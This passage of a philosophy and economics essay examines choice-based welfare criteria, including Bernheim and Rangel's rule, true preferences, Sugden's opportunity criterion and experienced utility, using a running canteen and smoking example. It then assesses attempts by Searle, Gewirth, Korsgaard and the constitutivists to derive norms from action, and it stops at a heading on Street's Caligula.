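Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to rank options only where a person's choices agree. Their rule is roughly that x is better for Ana than y if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the canteen also sells liquorice, and we have watched her on every kind of day:

| On the counter | At the front | Ana takes |
|---|---|---|
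| Cake, pears | Cake | Cake |
| Cake, pears | Pears | A pear |
| Cake, liquorice | Either | Cake |
| Pears, liquorice | Either | A pear |
| All three | Cake or liquorice | Cake |
| All three | Pears | A pear |

She never takes liquorice when she could have cake or a pear, so both are better for her than liquorice. But when cake and pears are both available, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. If the canteen could sell only one snack, the rule would support selling pears rather than liquorice, but it wouldn't settle the choice between pears and cake.

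The ranking may place x above y and y above z but leave x and z unranked. It can never form a circle, though. Suppose it placed cake above pears, pears above liquorice and liquorice above cake. With all three on the counter, the cake would rule out the pears, the pears would rule out the liquorice, and the liquorice would rule out the cake, so Ana could take nothing. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she would take something, so the circle is impossible.

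They also show that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling a choice. In the canteen, for example, to rank cake above pears we would have to say that Ana did worse on the days she took a pear when cake was available.

Following the choice she makes in most frames has two problems. The count depends on which frames we include, so the canteen could tilt it towards cake by putting cake at the front four days a week. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose someone ranks cake first, pears second and liquorice third in one frame, pears, liquorice, cake in another, and liquorice, cake, pears in a third. Then two of the three frames favour cake over pears, two favour pears over liquorice, and two favour liquorice over cake. Kenneth Arrow found the same difficulty in combining the votes of different people.

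When conflicting choices put different prices on something, the rule gives a range for its value. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when they considered selling it. For other students, who were choosing between a mug and money, the median was $3.12. If one person gave both answers, the rule would imply that a mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. Buying it for $2 would make her better off and buying it for $8 would make her worse off, but at $5 we couldn't tell. Bernheim thinks economists should accept such partial answers rather than try to resolve the conflict.

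The gap is more serious for the tobacco memo. Suppose a colleague offers on Thursdays to do Ana's Friday shopping, and Ana asks for fruit. When she shops for herself on Friday, she buys cigarettes. Bernheim and Rangel discuss choices that reverse over time in this way. Some people would trust Thursday's choice, because the craving isn't influencing her then. Others would trust Friday's, because she fully appreciates what a cigarette is like only at that point. If we keep both choices, the rule does not rank cigarettes against fruit, so it can't support a claim in the memo that either is better for her.

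Bernheim and Rangel argue that treating "fruit chosen on Thursday" and "fruit chosen on Friday" as different options would remove the conflict between Ana's choices, but would also make those choices useless to anyone deciding for her. If an option includes who chooses it and when, then fruit that a minister chooses for Ana is a third option, which she has never had the chance to choose or refuse. So they suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when someone else makes the decision. A car's colour stays the same, so a planner can sensibly ask whether Ana would choose the red one. The moment at which Ana chooses does not stay the same, so they would treat it as a frame.

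They also allow an analyst to discard some choices before applying the rule, if there is good reason to think they are a poor guide. Fruit is better for Ana if the memo's writer discards what she does on Friday, and cigarettes are better for her if the writer discards what she asks for on Thursday. The rule never overrules the remaining choices, but here the decision about what to discard determines the answer.

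Choices that agree across frames can mislead too. If nobody had ever offered to do Ana's shopping, we would have only her Friday choices to go on, and on Fridays she buys cigarettes wherever the shop puts them. The rule would then rank cigarettes above fruit, even if she spent every Friday wishing she could stop.

### Looking for a true preference

Another approach is to work out what Ana would choose if nothing distorted her thinking. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein begin *Nudge* (2008) with a cafeteria whose director can change what people eat by rearranging the food. They want the director to arrange it so that customers are "better off, as judged by themselves". The director can't learn those judgements from what people buy, because that depends on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein therefore look to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited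 cognitive ability and complete self-control.

This approach gives up consumer sovereignty, because it treats some choices as errors, but keeps normative context-independence. It assumes that without the limits on her thinking, Ana would have the same preference between cake and a pear wherever the canteen put them.

Some economists try to find such answers with statistics. Consider two choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais:

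- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Many people take the certain money in the first case and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. They can't be maximising expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. If we set the utility of getting nothing at zero, their first choice implies that

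u(500,000) > 0.1 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000),

and therefore that 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.1 × u(2,500,000). Their second choice implies the reverse.

In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed estimating how far a person's choices depart from expected utility, then calculating what that person would choose without those departures. A doctor might use this to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent.

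Infante and colleagues ask what error, if any, people made when they answered Allais's questions. These people had been told the probabilities and could have repeated them correctly. They seem to care more about the difference between certainty and 99% than about the difference between 11% and 10%. The calculation removes this concern because the economist thinks choices ought to satisfy expected utility theory, a stronger norm of consistency than the one Ana's receipts had to meet.

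### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think the search for true preferences relies on a strange picture of people. In this picture, each of us has an *inner rational agent* with stable, complete preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell of inattention, bad arithmetic and weak will that keeps it from getting what it wants. Economists who correct people's choices are supposedly trying to find out what the inner agent prefers.

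One objection is that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. In one experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to choose unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier. The likely explanation is that hungry people pay more attention to how filling a food is. But people who choose after lunch also pay more attention to some features than others. The same kind of explanation covers both choices, without assuming an inner agent who wanted the healthy snack all along.

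For their other objection, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control, but otherwise has the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe. Like Ana, Joe takes whichever food the cafeteria displays most prominently. SuperReasoner might do the same. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not determine which is better overall. If it doesn't, and he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no error of reasoning by taking it.

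A defender could insist that a perfectly rational person must settle on one ranking and stick to it. Infante and colleagues reply that SuperReasoner would then have to invent a preference between cake and fruit. We might be unable to discover which one he invented, and either way, Joe did not already have it. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who claims to have discovered what Joe really wants.

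They don't object to economists who merely tidy up the data. A model of unemployment might give every job seeker one home address, although some people have two and some have none. The modeller has to assign each person an address, but wouldn't claim to have found a true home that the person had failed to notice. Economists could simplify Joe's preferences in the same way, as long as they don't claim to be correcting his mistakes.

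In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches defends a narrower idea of true preference. Suppose Joe is committed to his health. He cares about it from one month to the next, endorses this on reflection, and treats it as a reason for acting. He plans to eat fruit but takes cake when he sees it. DesRoches would say that the plan shows Joe's true preference, and that fulfilling it would be evidence that he is better off. Infante and colleagues had described a less settled Joe, who cares about his health but also thinks life should have room for small pleasures. He enjoys cake at the counter and regrets it when he looks in the mirror, and they see no reason to treat the preference he has at the mirror as his true one.

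Both descriptions fit some people. DesRoches admits that not every choice involves a commitment, and Ana probably has none about cake and pears. But she has tried to quit smoking four times, which suggests that she is committed to quitting. An economist could take that commitment as evidence that Friday's cigarettes are bad for her, if we also assume that people's lasting commitments are a better guide to what is good for them than their passing inclinations. That assumption is plausible, but it is a claim about which of her attitudes should count.

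### Thoma's reply

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees that the search for one complete true preference fails. If true preferences are mental states people already have, everyone whose choices change with the framing is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of people who make Allais's pair of choices. If true preferences are instead those people would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. Railton's fully informed A+, for example, wants no more information, though the actual person may.

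Thoma nevertheless thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's rule can be defended. The rule ranks two options only if a person chooses consistently between them. Robert Sugden had grouped it with the other theories of true preference because it seemed to assume that only consistent choices express what the person really wants. Thoma replies that we can base welfare on something other than preferences between whole options. Ana, for example, wants her snacks to be tasty, healthy and cheap. She combines these desires into an overall preference only when she has to choose, and they may be too vague for there to be a single right way to combine them.

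On this view, when Ana takes cake one day and a pear the next, both choices can be acceptable ways of weighing taste against health. The rule doesn't rank cake against pears, because her desires don't or because we lack the evidence to call either choice a mistake. If she always refuses liquorice, that is good evidence that it serves her desires less well, however she weighs them. We don't have to assume that there is an inner rational agent behind her inconsistent choices.

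This is a good defence of the rule for snacks, but it is less convincing for Ana's Fridays. A craving could make her choose cigarettes in every frame, and that wouldn't show that they best serve what she cares about. Thoma would let an economist discard a choice only on clear evidence that it rests on a misunderstanding, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth refuses mince pies because she thinks they contain meat. Ana's craving involves no misunderstanding, so this exception doesn't cover it.

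Thoma also worries about the exception itself. Many people defer to others' choices out of respect, even when they think the choices are bad for the chooser. If respect requires us to accept someone's mistaken view of what is worth having, why doesn't it also require accepting her mistaken view of how to get it?

### Ranking opportunities

Sugden avoids the problem by not asking which snack is better for Ana. Under his *opportunity criterion*, she gains whenever she keeps every option she had and gets at least one more. He thinks of her as a continuing, responsible person who treats her past, present and future choices as her own, whether or not she now approves of them. The criterion therefore doesn't require those choices to be consistent.

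If the canteen adds liquorice to the counter, Ana's opportunities grow, even if she never takes any. If it replaces the cake with liquorice and keeps the pears, the criterion doesn't rank the two counters, because neither offers everything the other does. Thoma points out that Sugden's ranking is therefore also incomplete. The criterion does rank having no tobacco tax above having one, at least if Ana gets nothing in return, because without the tax she can afford everything she could afford with it, and more.

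Ana may not want that answer. If she has asked the shopkeeper not to serve her, she is trying to reduce her own opportunities. Sugden could say that she is free to make such arrangements and that a tax is different because someone else imposes it. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on a view about who may limit her choices and doesn't show that more opportunities make her life go better.

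Influences that people don't notice are also hard for this approach to handle. A baker may put the best cakes in the window, and a supermarket may pump a scent through its vents to make people hungry. Neither changes the customers' options. One way to distinguish the two cases is to count a choice only when the chooser knows about the frames that affect it. This would exclude the scent, if customers are unaware of it, and would give people a reason to publicise such tricks. But knowledge can't be enough by itself, since Ana knows about her craving and it still affects her choice.

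### Measuring experience

Kahneman proposed measuring how people feel instead of what they choose. His *experienced utility* is the pleasure or pain of an experience, as distinct from *decision utility*, the weight an option has in someone's decision. An observer would rate how good or bad each moment is for Ana and add up the ratings over the whole period. If quitting meant six bad weeks followed by many slightly better years, the total could favour quitting, even if she did not choose to quit in any frame. This conflicts with normative individualism, and Kahneman accepted that policies could be improvements even when people did not report being happier or more satisfied.

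It is unclear why the total should have this authority. Ana may care more about how she remembers a year than about the sum of its moments, and the two can differ. Kahneman later came to think that remembered satisfaction might matter more. Choosing between the sum and her memory means deciding what is good for her, and we cannot settle that from any record of her feelings.

Asking her how happy she is would raise the same problem. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, give the example of Norman, who rates his hunger at 3 and his tiredness at 6, where higher numbers mean he feels better. Suppose he rates his happiness at 4 and his satisfaction at 5. If each is a weighted average of the first two ratings, he gives hunger twice the weight of tiredness when asked about "happiness", and half the weight when asked about "satisfaction". His answers depend on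 what he associates with each word, which is not a reason to prefer either set of weights.

### When choosing is part of the experience

Bernheim and colleagues are mainly interested in a problem that arises even when choices are consistent. Suppose Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always divides it equally because she would feel guilty if she didn't, but she would love someone else to make the decision and give her everything. It would be wrong to infer from her choices that she is better off with an equal split.

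We can't fix this by asking Norma whether she would like to hand the decision to someone who will give her all the money. She would say no, because if she said yes she would still be responsible for the result and feel guilty. Suppose her choices maximise U(X, x), where X is the set of options she faces and x is the one she picks. They also maximise U(X, x) + W(X) for any function W, because W(X) is the same whatever she picks from X. Her choices therefore can't show how much she likes or dislikes facing the decision.

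The researchers tried to measure this in an online experiment. In one of the games, a participant could take $2.00 and give a partner $0.50, or take $4.00 and give the partner nothing. In other rounds, a computer chose the division. After each round, participants rated seven feelings and judgements, including guilt, pride, fairness and happiness, on a five-point scale. The researchers used the games in which participants chose to estimate how much weight each rating carried in their choices. They then used the same weights to compare divisions chosen by participants with identical ones chosen by the computer.

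By this measure, participants were better off with any given division when the computer had chosen it, provided they did not see the alternative. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. Inferring people's welfare from their choices would therefore overstate how much they gained from a more equal division, and could even imply that they would rather be assigned the equal division when they would rather be assigned the unequal one. The happiness and satisfaction ratings also missed some of what mattered to people's choices.

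This is strong evidence that choosing can change how people feel about what they get. Inferring their welfare from their feelings requires the further premise, which Bernheim and colleagues state openly, that people fundamentally want to be in certain states of mind. Someone might reject this premise because she wants her friend to have the money, not merely to feel that she has been fair. For her, an unequal division imposed by the computer could be worse even if it left her feeling better.

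### When a "mistake" contains a norm

Several of these approaches discard mistaken choices, so their results depend on what the analyst counts as a mistake. Sometimes the analyst can identify one using only the chooser's own aims as the standard. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma can have a red box of apples or a yellow box of pears. She prefers apples to pears, but she takes the yellow box because she looked inside both earlier and now misremembers it as containing bananas, her favorite. Bernheim calls a choice a mistake when the person misunderstands the options, despite having the information to understand them, and would otherwise have chosen differently. We can check both conditions by opening the box and asking Norma which fruit she likes.

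Similarly, Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical electricity. The claim that Norma took the wrong box *for her purposes* is factual, but we still need a normative premise to conclude that she would be better off with the apples, or that somebody should correct such mistakes.

Ana's reversal between Thursday and Friday is different. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows that choices like hers fit several theories that disagree about which choice is the mistake. Suppose a packet of cigarettes gives her 10 units of pleasure on Friday and a cough that costs her 12 on Saturday, and that her choices give anything in the future half the weight of the present:

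- On Friday, buying is worth 10 − ½ × 12 = 4, so she buys.
- On Thursday, the same purchase is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −1, so she asks for fruit.

One theory is that Ana really cares equally about every day but has an irrational attraction to the present. By her true preference, the packet is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and buying it is a mistake. Another theory is that she really cares half as much about each day as about the day before it, but has an irrational anxiety about the more distant future. By that preference, the packet is worth 10 − 6 = 4 on Friday. On Thursday, it is worth 5 − 3 = 2, because Friday counts for half and Saturday for a quarter, so asking for fruit is the mistake. Both theories predict what she does on both days.

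We can check for a hidden norm by swapping the labels in the analyst's explanation, so that the "bias" becomes part of the preference and part of the preference becomes a bias. If the new version predicts every choice equally well, the analyst cannot have identified the mistake from the choices alone. The analyst might have other evidence, such as Ana saying that she regrets Fridays and never regrets Thursdays. Her regrets are facts about her, but they count against Friday's choice only if they have more authority than her cravings. If the analyst has no such evidence and just thinks that people ought to care equally about every day, the norm comes from the analyst.

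Definitions can also depend on an unstated norm. Bernheim warns that economists often define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and then define true preferences as those revealed by choices that are not mistaken. Because each definition relies on the other, economists can't apply either without a standard from elsewhere.

In the canteen, position explains Ana's choice of a pear just as well as her choice of cake. An analyst who treats only the cake as a mistake caused by bias must therefore be relying on something else, most likely the belief that pears are better for her. That belief may be true, and there may be good medical evidence about how each food affects her body. But the case for pears then rests on the value of health, and the finding that the counter's layout affects her choices does not strengthen it.

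## Deriving value from action itself

Anyone who says that pears are better for Ana than cake has to add a value, such as health, that her choices at the counter don't supply. Some philosophers think we can avoid adding a value of our own. If acting already commits Ana to valuing something, we need only point out that commitment.

### Seeing some good in what one does

The simplest version of this idea, which philosophers call the *guise of the good*, is that people desire or intentionally do only what seems good to them in some way. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, traces it to Plato and says its main attraction is that we seem to understand an action only when we know what the agent saw in it. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. If he also denies that there is anything desirable about having it, we no longer understand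 what he is telling us.

If the thesis is true, something about buying cigarettes seems good to Ana each time she buys them. The appeal may be only ten minutes' relief from a craving, and she may still think that fruit would be far better. The thesis also concerns only how things seem to Ana, so it might let us infer what she values from what she does, but we would still need an argument that she *ought* to value it.

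Even the step to what she values is doubtful. Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that philosophers had tied motivation much too closely to value. A depressed man may see that it would be good to visit his friends and yet have no wish to go, which counts against the claim that we want whatever we judge good. Perverse people are evidence against the converse, that we want only what we judge good. Tenenbaum mentions Augustine, who wrote that he had stolen pears because stealing them was forbidden.

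Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", and wants a theory with room for agents who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". Besides giving examples, he compares desire with belief and fantasy. If Ana believes that the shop is open, she treats this as true until she finds evidence that it has closed. If she fantasises that she owns the shop, she also treats something as true, but only in imagination, without trying to get the facts right. Her fantasy is therefore not a judgement about who owns the shop, and it doesn't justify her in concluding anything.

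A desire treats its object as something to bring about. Velleman argues that to be a judgement of value, it would also have to aim at being correct about what is really worth bringing about, as a belief aims at being true. He sees no sign that desires have this aim. They do respond to what is possible, since Ana can wish that she had never started smoking but can't desire it in the way she desires a cigarette. However, they need not respond to evidence that their object is worthless. Velleman concludes that a desire can no more justify an action than a fantasy can justify a belief.

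Tenenbaum answers that a desire might be an *appearance* of value instead of a judgement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Similarly, hitting his opponent might look good to Watson's squash player even though he judges that there is no good in it. This may rescue the thesis, but it also makes it less useful for our purpose. If Ana's craving is an appearance of this kind, it doesn't show that she values smoking, just as the illusion doesn't show that anyone believes the lines are unequal.

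Defenders also have to say what "good" means. If it means something specific, such as pleasure, the thesis is false, because people plainly act for other things. If it means "whatever the agent is aiming at", the thesis is true but trivial. Tenenbaum thinks a meaning between these two is possible, and that counterexamples alone won't settle the dispute. According to Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams thought it takes an "extra step" to get from pursuing something to thinking it good. Fix's recent defence, *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities* (2026), treats the thesis as a claim about the nature of our capacity to act, which allows for odd cases where someone acts without seeing any good in it. If such cases are possible, we can't deduce from a purchase that the buyer saw any good in it.

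### Searle on promising

John Searle's argument starts from an action that creates obligations. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, asks us to consider these five statements:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

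Statement 1 is about the noises Jones made, and statement 5 is about what he ought to do. Searle adds premises to get from each statement to the next, and argues that none of them has to be normative. Between 1 and 2 he adds that the circumstances were right (for example, both men spoke English and Jones wasn't joking or acting) and that saying these words in such circumstances *is* promising. Between 2 and 3 he adds that promising is, by definition, taking on an obligation. The last two steps need only the condition that other things are equal, because something might have released Jones from his obligation or outweighed it.

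Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, challenge the steps from 3 to 5, where the proviso "other things being equal" comes in. Searle says that other things are equal as long as nobody can in fact give a reason why Jones shouldn't pay. If this means that nobody has offered such a reason, the proviso is factual, but people can overlook good reasons. If it means that no good reason exists, the proviso is itself a normative claim. Searle can instead move the proviso into the conclusion. "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still normative, so he would still have derived an ought from facts. That seems right, so a critic has to look for a flaw earlier in the argument.

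In *The Promising Game* (1964), R. M. Hare accepts that we can report, as a fact, how English speakers use the word "promise". But he argues that to conclude that Jones has an obligation, we have to use the word ourselves and accept its rule that people who say such things in such circumstances ought to do what they said. Accepting that rule means accepting a moral principle. Hare compares promising with baseball, where the rules imply that a batter who is out ought to leave the field, but only for people who accept those rules.

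Searle had anticipated something like this. He thinks that "people ought to keep their promises" is as empty as "triangles have three sides", since recognising something as a promise means granting that, other things being equal, the promiser ought to keep it. Whether we should have an institution of promising is a separate question, which people ask from outside the institution. He also considers an anthropologist who works through the five statements while studying a foreign people and concludes only that, *according to them*, Jones ought to pay. Searle replies that this is a parallel argument about what people think, and that the original argument is still valid when we take its words literally.

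We can test this reply on a worse institution. Suppose that in some regiment, slapping an officer with a glove counts as challenging him, and a challenge by definition puts him under an obligation to fight a duel. If somebody slaps Captain Brown, then by Searle's steps Brown has been challenged, has an obligation to fight and, other things being equal, ought to fight. Someone who thinks duelling codes give nobody a reason to act can accept every fact about the regiment and still reject this conclusion, because she thinks Brown has an obligation only according to the code. If Searle answers that duelling codes don't create real obligations, he needs a reason to think promises do, and facts about how people use words won't provide one. So Hare seems to be right that we overlook the principle in the case of promising because almost all of us accept it.

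Even if Searle's argument worked, it would apply only to actions by which people take on obligations. When Ana asks for a packet of cigarettes at the counter, she perhaps takes on an obligation to pay for it, but she doesn't take on an obligation to value smoking. If she has promised her daughter to quit, Searle's argument implies that, other things being equal, she ought not to buy the packet.

### Gewirth's first step, from acting to valuing

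People can reject duelling codes, and perhaps even promising, but everyone acts for purposes. Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts there. The agent goes through the argument in the first person:

1. I do X for purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. Freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me, because I need them to achieve any purpose.
4. I must have them.
5. I have a right to them, so other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
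6. I have this right simply because I am an agent, so every agent has it.

"Freedom" here means control over one's own behaviour, and "well-being" means what people generally need to act successfully, from life and health to education and income. Gewirth argues that each agent, from her own point of view, would contradict herself if she denied that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* stresses that he doesn't deduce these rights directly from the fact that people act.

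The step from 1 to 2 infers value from behaviour. Gewirth argues that an agent who freely chooses to pursue a goal rather than do nothing must regard the goal as worth pursuing. Piper, in *The Problem of Moral Justification*, objects that people can feel contempt for their own goals, or note with detached interest that they are pursuing something they don't care about. Being moved to act is different from judging, so even someone who wants a thing need not have evaluated it favourably.

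A defender can point out that Gewirth means very little by "good". A burglar thinks it good to get into the house only in the sense that he thinks it worth doing by his own standards, whatever they are. If "E is good" just means "I am aiming at E", the step can't fail, but it adds nothing to the first statement, and the rest of the argument can rely only on the fact that the agent is aiming at something. If it means that E is worth aiming at, the step does add something, but it doesn't always hold. A man who absent-mindedly picks at a scab could stop whenever he liked, and he may see nothing worth doing in it.

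Gewirth is concerned with voluntary action, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an addiction that weakens someone's control over her behaviour also reduces her freedom in his sense. He could therefore say that if Ana hates her craving, she isn't fully acting when she gives in to it, so she is no counterexample. That is reasonable for severe addiction, but it means nobody can apply the first step to Ana's receipts without finding out how much control she had.

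Even where the step works, it lets the writer of the tobacco memo conclude only that *Ana holds* her purpose to be good.

### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Regan (1999) argues in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods* that even if Ana thinks her purpose is good, she is committed to valuing much less than Gewirth supposes. Regan's example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing rituals. Zeke needs the freedom to worship Baal, but it isn't clear why he must value the freedom to worship anyone else. He may not even need to value the freedom to choose Baal. If Baal wants only that certain human bodies make certain movements, Zeke could be content for the priests to move his body with electrodes in his brain. He also doesn't have to value staying alive if Baal asks for worship only as long as the worshipper lives.

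Gewirth's defenders answer that freedom is a general capacity, so nobody can be free to paint a house blue without also being free to paint it orange. Regan finds this somewhat plausible for a person's inner ability to choose, though he rejects it even there, and not at all plausible for freedom from interference. A town council could easily permit blue houses and ban orange ones. Some listeners complained that Zeke, who has no commitment to freedom in general, is a fanatic. Most people do have many purposes and expect to acquire more, so they have good reason to want freedom in general. But Gewirth needs every agent to be committed to it simply by acting, and a single fanatic who isn't is enough to refute that claim.

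The step from 4 to 5 has attracted more criticism. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, defends it by supposing that the agent denies having a right to freedom and well-being:

- She must then deny that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone.
- So she must accept that other people may take them away.
- So she must accept that it is permissible for her to be without them.
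- But she has already accepted that she must have them, so she contradicts herself.

Martin Golding objects that "must" and "may" have different senses here. "I must have freedom" states what the agent needs, whereas "other people may take it" gives them moral permission. Gewirth replies that both words rest on the same standard, the agent's own needs. He calls the resulting right *prudential*, since she claims it for her own purposes, and he thinks it becomes a moral right only at step 6, when she has to grant it to everyone.

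Golding also imagined an amoralist who never uses the language of rights and so neither claims nor denies having any. Gewirth grants that this objection would succeed if a prudent person could do without "ought", but argues that nobody can. If Ana's building is on fire and she can survive only by taking the stairs, she must accept "I ought to take the stairs". So she must also accept "I ought to be free to take the stairs", and therefore "other people ought not to stop me".

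The last part of this argument doesn't follow. A chess player who is about to lose her queen ought, by the standard of winning, to move it to safety, but she needn't think that her opponent ought to let her. Gewirth could reply that the rules of chess permit the opponent to trap her queen, whereas nothing permits a neighbour to block the stairs in a fire. That is true, but it depends on a moral view about what neighbours owe each other, which is the kind of view the argument was supposed to establish. If we stick to Ana's own needs as the standard, "other people ought not to stop me" means only that her purposes will suffer if they do. When she grants the same to Carl next door, she accepts only that *his* purposes will suffer if she stops him, and she can accept that without caring whether they do.

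*Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, by Beyleveld, gives a more careful version of the argument. It starts from the principle that if Ana needs something to achieve an end, she ought to secure it or give up the end. Since she needs some general conditions in order to act at all, she ought to defend her possession of them, unless she is willing to accept damage to her ability to act. Beyleveld says that agents who deny such principles misunderstand what it is to be an agent and in effect deny that they are agents.

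Beyleveld uses Gewirth's argument about sufficiency to show that Ana must grant Carl the same right she claims for herself. Suppose Ana must hold, simply because she is an agent, that she has a right to the conditions of action. If she said that the right depended on something else about her, such as her intelligence, she would imply that she might not have it if she were less intelligent. But she must claim it as long as she is an agent, whatever else is true of her. So she must hold that being an agent is enough to have the right, and therefore that Carl, who is also an agent, has it too.

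This ingenious argument seems to confuse what makes Ana *claim* the right with what would *give* her the right. Anyone who can think must accept "I am here" about herself, simply because she is a thinker, but it doesn't follow that Ana must accept that Carl is here too. Beyleveld could answer that rights, unlike locations, need a ground, and that the same ground must give the same right to everyone who has it. Most of us would agree. But Ana could then say that the ground of her claim is that *her* purposes are at stake, which is not true of Carl's claim, and Beyleveld would have to show why that can't be a ground. Beyleveld also offers other arguments for this step and acknowledges that people dispute it heavily.

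### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), also starts from choosing ends, but looks for the source of their value. In outline:

1. I choose an end, so I take it to be worth pursuing.
2. It isn't worth pursuing in itself, but only because it matters to me.
3. So I treat my own choice as able to make things worth pursuing.
4. So I must value myself as someone who can reflect and choose ends, a capacity that Korsgaard, following Kant, calls my *humanity*.
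5. Other people have the same humanity, so I must value theirs.

The first step again assumes that we see some good in whatever we choose. Many people would also reject the second step. If Ana buys fruit for her daughter, she probably thinks the child's health is worth protecting whether or not it matters to Ana.

The step from 3 to 4 faces a different difficulty, because something can make other things valuable without being valuable itself. Thirst makes a glass of water worth having, but nobody has to value thirst. Korsgaard can answer that, unlike thirst, we treat our choices as having authority over what we do, and that giving something authority is a way of valuing it. This answer has some force, but Ana gives her choices authority only over herself, so it doesn't explain why she must respect Carl's. Korsgaard also answers that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If Carl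 shouts at Ana to stop hurting him, she can't hear this as mere noise, and in understanding him she acknowledges a reason to stop. A critic can reply that Ana may understand that Carl has a reason to want her to stop without acknowledging that she has a reason to stop.

Even someone who accepts one of these arguments can't use it to work out from Ana's receipts what in particular she ought to value. Gewirth's conclusion concerns freedom and well-being, and Korsgaard's concerns the capacity to choose. Both arguments use only what all actions have in common, so each reaches the same conclusion whether Ana spends her Fridays buying cigarettes, fruit or nothing at all. They may even count against smoking, because health is part of well-being in Gewirth's sense and addiction can weaken the capacity that Korsgaard thinks she ought to value.

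### Why be an agent?

*Constitutivism* is the view that norms such as these come from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch attacked it in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose that nobody counts as an agent without a certain aim. Enoch imagines someone who replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." She is content to be a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks the aim, and Enoch asks why she should care that she isn't an agent. The rules of chess give us a reason to move a knight in a certain way only if we have some reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch argues, the rules of agency bind us only if we have some reason to be agents, and that reason can't come from the rules.

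Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls under it, since anyone who plays chess, or stops playing, is acting. Second, we can't step outside it to ask whether it is worthwhile. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether to continue, but someone who considers whether to go on being an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Ferrero accepts that some things have no interest in the standards of agency, but argues that they can't challenge those standards. Something that merely recited the shmagent's objection would not be owed an answer.

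People can also choose to leave agency, most drastically by suicide. But Ferrero points out that a person deciding whether to do so is still looking for a good enough reason, and so is still following the standards of agency.

Enoch considers a participant who can't leave the game but plays "half-heartedly", without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero answers that we understand such alienation only in ordinary activities. A man who plays chess at gunpoint may care only about staying alive, but he still makes the moves intentionally. Pretending to be an agent would likewise be a genuine action.

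Beyleveld makes a related reply. If a shmagent pursues purposes voluntarily, she is an agent on Gewirth's definition, and calling herself something else doesn't release her from what agents must accept. If she doesn't, she has no purposes for which she could want a reason. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

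These replies answer the person who claims to stand outside agency and demands a reason to enter it, but it is less clear that they show agency's standards to be *correct*. Ferrero discusses a similar worry about arguments against scepticism about knowledge. In 1968 Barry Stroud objected that such arguments can show that we must believe something without showing that it is true. Ferrero suspects that arguments about agency may do better, and adds that even the more modest result is significant, because it means that the sceptic could not persuade any fully rational person.

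"Every agent must, on pain of contradiction, accept that she ought to value her freedom" is a claim about what agents can coherently think. To conclude that she *ought* to value her freedom, we need another premise, that agents ought to accept whatever they can't coherently deny. Beyleveld states a principle much like this as the method's test of a binding principle. Perhaps no one can argue against this premise without relying on it. That would make it unusually secure, but the argument would still need it as a bridge from "is" to "ought", as the barrier theorem would lead us to expect.

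Ferrero also makes clear that he isn't trying to show that any particular moral norm follows from the nature of agency. The standards that nobody can escape seem to be very general, such as responding to reasons and taking the means to one's ends. The more an argument adds to these, the easier it is to imagine an agent like Zeke who lacks what it adds.

### Street's Caligula

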